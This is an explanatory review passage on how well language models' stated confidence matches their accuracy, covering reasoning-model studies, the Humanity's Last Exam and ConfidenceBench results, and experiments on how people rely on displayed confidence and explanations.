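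ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length more directly by running GPT-5 on ConfidenceBench at three settings of reasoning effort, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The standard deviation across runs was 0.006 to 0.016, so moving from low to standard effort may have helped a little, but high effort brought no further gain.

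Reinforcement learning for reasoning can leave stated confidence almost unchanged. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, three small open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) gave fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems a confidence below 0.5, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. The paper argues that the distribution of stated confidence before reinforcement learning, which it calls the confidence prior, limits what later training can achieve.

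The reason is that reinforcement learning only learns from what the model actually writes. If the model states a confidence value with probability π, the training signal for that value is

π · (u − J)

where u is the value's expected reward and J is the average reward over all the values the model might state. Suppose that 0.3 would be the right confidence for a hard question, but the model states it only once in 1,000 attempts. The signal is then a thousandth of the reward difference, so training hardly makes 0.3 more common, however much better it would score.

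The table shows how different kinds of training affect Qwen3-8B, with results averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems like those in training and eight sets of other questions. RLCR is the method described earlier that adds the Brier score to the reward.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
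| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT, the paper's remedy, trains the model on example answers before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of 50 attempts are right, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Every target value appears equally often in training, so the model also learns to state low confidence.

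Even after RLCR, the model's confidence changed too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. CalibSFT improved this, though the model remained a weak forecaster on unfamiliar subjects. Its Brier score there was 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.248 that a constant forecast of 45.7% would have scored.

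These results may differ because the uncertainty comes from different sources. In LifeEval, it is mostly uncertainty about the world, which a model can estimate step by step from what it knows about lifespans. In a mathematics problem, the uncertainty is about whether the model has made a mistake, and writing out more steps may not reveal a mistake it has already overlooked. No experiment here varies both the length of the reasoning and the source of the uncertainty, so this explanation is untested.

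### Sounding unsure

Reasoning models also express confidence through their wording, as in "this must be 12" or "wait, maybe not". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether such wording matches the model's internal confidence. For each step of the reasoning, they computed

match = 1 − |D − C|

D is how decisive a step's wording sounds, from 0 to 1, as rated by another language model. C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence in the step. If D is 0.95 and C is 0.60, the match is 0.65. The researchers estimated C in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with hidden states, and from how often ten new continuations agreed with the original step.

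The two main models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had average scores between 0.66 and 0.78 for how well the decisiveness of their wording matched their internal confidence. These scores are not very impressive, because wording that always sounded 0.5 certain would score 0.75 if internal confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result also depended on how internal confidence was estimated. Across whole reasoning texts, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the estimate from new continuations.

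Gani and colleagues then compared ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B wrote about ten times as much as the original. Its decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but its internal confidence stayed above 0.9 by the hidden-state estimate. The match between the two therefore fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Llama 3.1 8B changed similarly. Prompts that had improved the match in ordinary models made almost no difference in reasoning models.

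By this measure, the extra caution is unfaithful, but it may still bring the stated confidence closer to the model's accuracy. The small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 40% of the SuperGPQA questions correctly. If the fine-tuned Qwen model did about as well, sounding 58% certain would be better calibrated than sounding 96% certain. A model that is confident in its wrong answers and sounds confident also gets a perfect match, because the comparison doesn't include accuracy. It therefore can't show whether the extra caution improves calibration.

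The hard-easy effect also appeared in how certain the models' wording sounded. The small DeepSeek-R1 model was right on 63% of olympiad mathematics problems, and its wording sounded 83% certain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it was right 6% of the time, and its wording still sounded 68% certain.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects, and the best-known test for which frontier models have published calibration figures. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence, and another model compares the answer with the reference solution. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE:

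RMS calibration error = √(Σ w · (a − c)²)

Here w is each group's share of the answers, a is its accuracy and c is its average confidence, as in ECE. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. For the hundred answers in the first section, ECE is 0.12, but the RMS error is √(0.6 × 0.20²) = 0.155.

An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists results from Scale AI as of February 2026:

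| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points |

On the current leaderboard, the most accurate model is right 54.8% of the time and has a calibration error of 39 points, while models with an accuracy below 10% have errors of 69 to 89 points. Much of this difference could come from accuracy alone, because a model that always stated 90% confidence would have an error of 85 points at 5% accuracy and 35 points at 55%.

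Comparing models of nearly equal accuracy avoids this problem. Two models near the top of the leaderboard are right 46.50% and 46.44% of the time, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points. The first model's stated confidence is therefore much closer to its accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports significantly lower calibration errors for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini than for their predecessors.

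Calibration errors on this exam are probably larger than in ordinary use. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer, which favours questions where models are confidently wrong. Some reference answers are also disputed. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as overconfident if the reference answer is wrong.

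Results on ConfidenceBench show how much measured calibration depends on the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of only 0.069 and was underconfident on every type of question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 0.086. The switch from RMS error to ECE doesn't fully explain the contrast with the 46-point RMS error on Humanity's Last Exam. If answers are grouped the same way for both measures, an ECE of 0.069 means the RMS error can be at most √0.069, or about 26 points.

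### Newer models and developers' own claims

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, as question-answering agents. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the evidence was either presented cleanly or buried. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. With so few answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 76% to 90%, still well below the stated confidence.

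When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence below 90 for only five of 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning, but 22 other wrong answers had a confidence of 90 or more. Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, and was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

On mathematical proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the worst confidence group, the errors were 0.50, 0.75 and 0.22, respectively, though a group with few answers can be far off by chance. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated with only 41% accuracy.

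Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public documents for the nine recent releases they reviewed, but some developers report related results. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. This assessment is Anthropic's own and covers behaviour such as resisting false premises and pressure. A model can do well on these measures and still be overconfident, for example by stating 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time.

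### Which results can be compared

These studies used different questions, prompts and measures, so their figures can't be combined into one ranking. Humanity's Last Exam uses RMS error, LifeEval compares confidence with known probabilities, and Gani and colleagues compare a model's wording with its internal confidence rather than with its accuracy. The table therefore uses only ConfidenceBench, where every model answered the same questions three times with the same prompt. The last column gives the Brier skill score, which measures how much a model's stated confidence improves on giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

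| ConfidenceBench | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Improvement on constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 44% |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0% |
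| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −48% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Gemini's is due more to its accuracy and Claude's more to its stated confidence. Small differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, since there are only 200 questions. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Flash-Lite is far too large to be due to chance, so good calibration in one model doesn't guarantee good calibration in a smaller model of the same generation.

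## What people do with displayed confidence and explanations

Good calibration improves a decision only if the person who sees the confidence acts on it. Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting its wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting its right ones. People don't know which answers are right, so they must judge in each case whether the model's answer or their own is more likely to be correct. Researchers often measure reliance by asking people to answer first, then showing them the model's answer and letting them change theirs.

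### When confidence can improve a decision

Suppose a calibrated skin classifier labels 100 photographs, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6. Without the classifier, two doctors each get 65 of the 100 cases right. The first doctor sees only the photographs, while the second also examines the patients, which helps most when the photograph is unclear.

| Right answers | Classifier | First doctor | Second doctor |
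|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases at confidence 0.9 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 cases at confidence 0.6 | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| All 100 cases | 75 | 65 | 65 |

The first doctor does best by always following the classifier, which gives 75 right answers. If she overruled it whenever its confidence was 0.6, she would get 45 + 25 = 70. The second doctor can follow it at 0.9 and use his own judgement at 0.6, which gives 45 + 35 = 80. Confidence lets him do better than the classifier because he has information about the unclear cases that the classifier lacks.

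He also needs the confidence to be calibrated. If the classifier displayed 0.95 and 0.85 instead, it would separate the two groups just as well. But a doctor who knows he is right about 70% of the unclear cases would see no reason to overrule a confidence of 0.85, and would end up with 75.

### Predicting incomes with a model's help

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people use confidence in this way. In the first experiment, 72 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000.

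After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. For each case, they made a prediction, saw some information from the model, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

The researchers varied three things, which produced eight groups of nine people. They showed or hid the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. They also showed or hid its prediction, so some participants had to decide, without seeing the model's answer, whether to let it handle the case. Finally, some participants could see marital status, which their model lacked, and knew that they had this extra information.

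Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often when the confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when the confidence was below 60%. Those who didn't see the confidence relied on the model about equally at every level. The pattern was the same when the model's prediction was hidden. Having the extra attribute didn't significantly change how much participants relied on the model.

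But showing confidence did not significantly improve the final answers. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was also more accurate than they were at every confidence level, so participants, like the first doctor, would not have done better by using their own judgement even when the model's confidence was low. When its confidence was high, participants usually agreed with its prediction already, so they had little to gain from following it more often.

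In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a feature attribution, a bar chart of SHAP scores, with each prediction instead of the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups from the first experiment who had seen the same model's predictions, one with its confidence and one without. The explanations had no noticeable effect on reliance, which stayed about the same at every confidence level. The final answers were no more accurate either. With only nine people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

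The charts also made the model's uncertainty hard to see. To see it, participants would have had to add up the bars and notice that they nearly cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants instead checked whether the main reasons were sensible. Marital status was often one of them, and it seems a sensible reason whether the model's confidence is high or low. An uncertainty attribution would show the sources of uncertainty directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

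### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations have reduced overreliance in other experiments, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped when they showed where and why the model might fail. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance by making people engage with the explanation before they decided. By contrast, the chart in the income experiment gave no obvious sign when the model was wrong, and participants could ignore it.

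Higher accuracy among a model's users doesn't necessarily mean that they are relying on it more appropriately. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Explanations led participants to accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong, and their accuracy rose because most of those answers were right. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same change in behaviour would have made their decisions worse.

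### Labels that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when displayed confidence is wrong. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, from a scripted "AI" that was right on ten of the puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. It was misleading on seven, where it was high for wrong advice or low for right advice, and on the other five it was medium.

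Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels calibrated, but the experiment comes closer to testing discrimination, because calibrated low-confidence advice would still be right some of the time. The two groups also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

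Participants rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low confidence, but the gap between helpful and misleading labels was much smaller, at 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who relied on user ratings might therefore choose a system that sounds certain over one whose confidence is informative.

### Does better calibration change what people do?

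Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, studied actions as well as ratings. In one experiment, 150 Mechanical Turk workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each before seeing the next.

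The researchers recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. This cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. They also tested a correction based on prospect theory, which describes how people perceive probabilities. According to this theory, a displayed probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an earlier estimate for people in the United States, people perceive a probability of 0.9 as 0.79 and 0.1 as 0.17. The correction reverses the formula to display a number that people should perceive as the calibrated probability. A calibrated probability of 0.79 should therefore appear as 0.90, although the approximate formula used in the experiments gives 0.94.

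Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between the predictions and people's actions. Combining calibration with the correction gave the highest correlation in both experiments. The difference from every other version was significant, except that for loans the combination wasn't significantly better than the correction alone. People rated their trust in the model about the same for all versions except a control with random outcomes, which they trusted least.

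A higher correlation means that people followed the predictions more closely, but not necessarily that they made better decisions. Correlation is also a weak test of calibration, since predictions that are uniformly too high can correlate perfectly with actions. The correction also leaves the displayed numbers uncalibrated, so anyone who takes 0.94 literally, or enters it into another calculation, will be overconfident.

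### Quiz teams with AI teammates

People in these experiments had little special knowledge to add. Gor and colleagues instead studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and competed together with 16 AI agents. The question writers tried to write questions that exposed different weaknesses in people and AI systems.

In one part of the game, an agent could answer on its own unless the team muted it. This is a delegation decision because the team has to make it before seeing the agent's answer. Teams mainly muted agents that had recently done badly, and the researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But only 9% of the teams' decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

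In the other part, each team gave an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence values and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. Picking a correct agent whenever there was one would have given 77.6%, so the teams contributed knowledge of their own.

Teams rarely gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one (1.7% of opportunities) or failed to adopt an agent's right answer (3.9%). But when one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Agreement between a person and a model can therefore mislead in the same way as agreement between models.

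Confidence only weakly predicted switching. An observer who watched recordings of the games found that confidence was the deciding factor in only about 2% of revised answers, and little more than half of those were right. One problem was that the agents' confidence values weren't comparable. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and another answered "nitrogen", which is correct, with 87%.

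Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Teams also favored explanations with quotations or wording similar to the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked among the best predictors of both trust and correctness. But the researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so agents that cited evidence may have persuaded teams for other reasons.

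### What readers infer from an answer

Most chatbots show no confidence value, so readers have to judge from the text how reliable an answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' own output probabilities. The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

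With the models' usual explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey. Participants were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so this overconfidence may be larger than in everyday use.

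Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across all three models, AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the text contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

These phrases strongly affected participants' estimates, which were lowest after "not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's output probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a simulation, since no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

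Better estimates might not have led to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. When the two differed, participants were right on 33% of those questions and the model was right on 39%.

### Speed and the illusion of confidence

Readers also draw conclusions from things other than the text. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 online participants each. In the first, participants watched a person or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the chooser seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both choosers' behaviour from the same data, so the two were equally fast and accurate.

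Participants thought that faster choices were more confident. They also rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46, although the two performed identically. The same bias appeared with general-knowledge questions, but not when the task was to name the emotion on a face. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm do well and another do badly. They later rated the first as more confident even when both were equally accurate, which suggests that the bias comes partly from beliefs about ability.

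However, a slower response can make a better impression. Washington Square News (2026) reports a study by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov at New York University, in which 240 participants rated slower chatbot responses as more useful and intelligent, although the content was the same. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes the delays as brief. The two studies measured different impressions, so they don't contradict each other. A chatbot's response time can depend on how busy its servers are, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

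### Choosing a display

The evidence supports showing a confidence value with each answer if someone has checked the calibration of these values on similar cases. Frequencies such as "right 7 times out of 10" worked in the income experiment, though no study here compared them directly with percentages. A chatbot can express doubt in its first sentence and give a short explanation that points to evidence the reader can check. If an interface shows confidence values from several models side by side, a developer should first recalibrate them on the same questions.

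It is less clear whether people should see the model's answer immediately. In the income, puzzle and quiz experiments, participants always formed their own view first. Someone who sees "mole, 0.9" before looking at the photograph may rely more on the classifier, so these results may not apply to ordinary software.

Most of the participants were online volunteers working for small payments on unfamiliar tasks. The quiz players were experts, but they lost only points for a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues cite two field studies of professionals. In one, judges ignored helpful recommendations about bail, while in the other, physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI system's suggestions. Neither study recorded how people weighed the system's confidence against their own judgement.

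A hospital would therefore have to test a display with its own doctors. It could measure the accuracy of their final decisions with and without the confidence value, and compare both results to the model's own accuracy. If the doctors are no more accurate than the model even when its confidence is low, giving them information the model lacks would probably help more than a better display.
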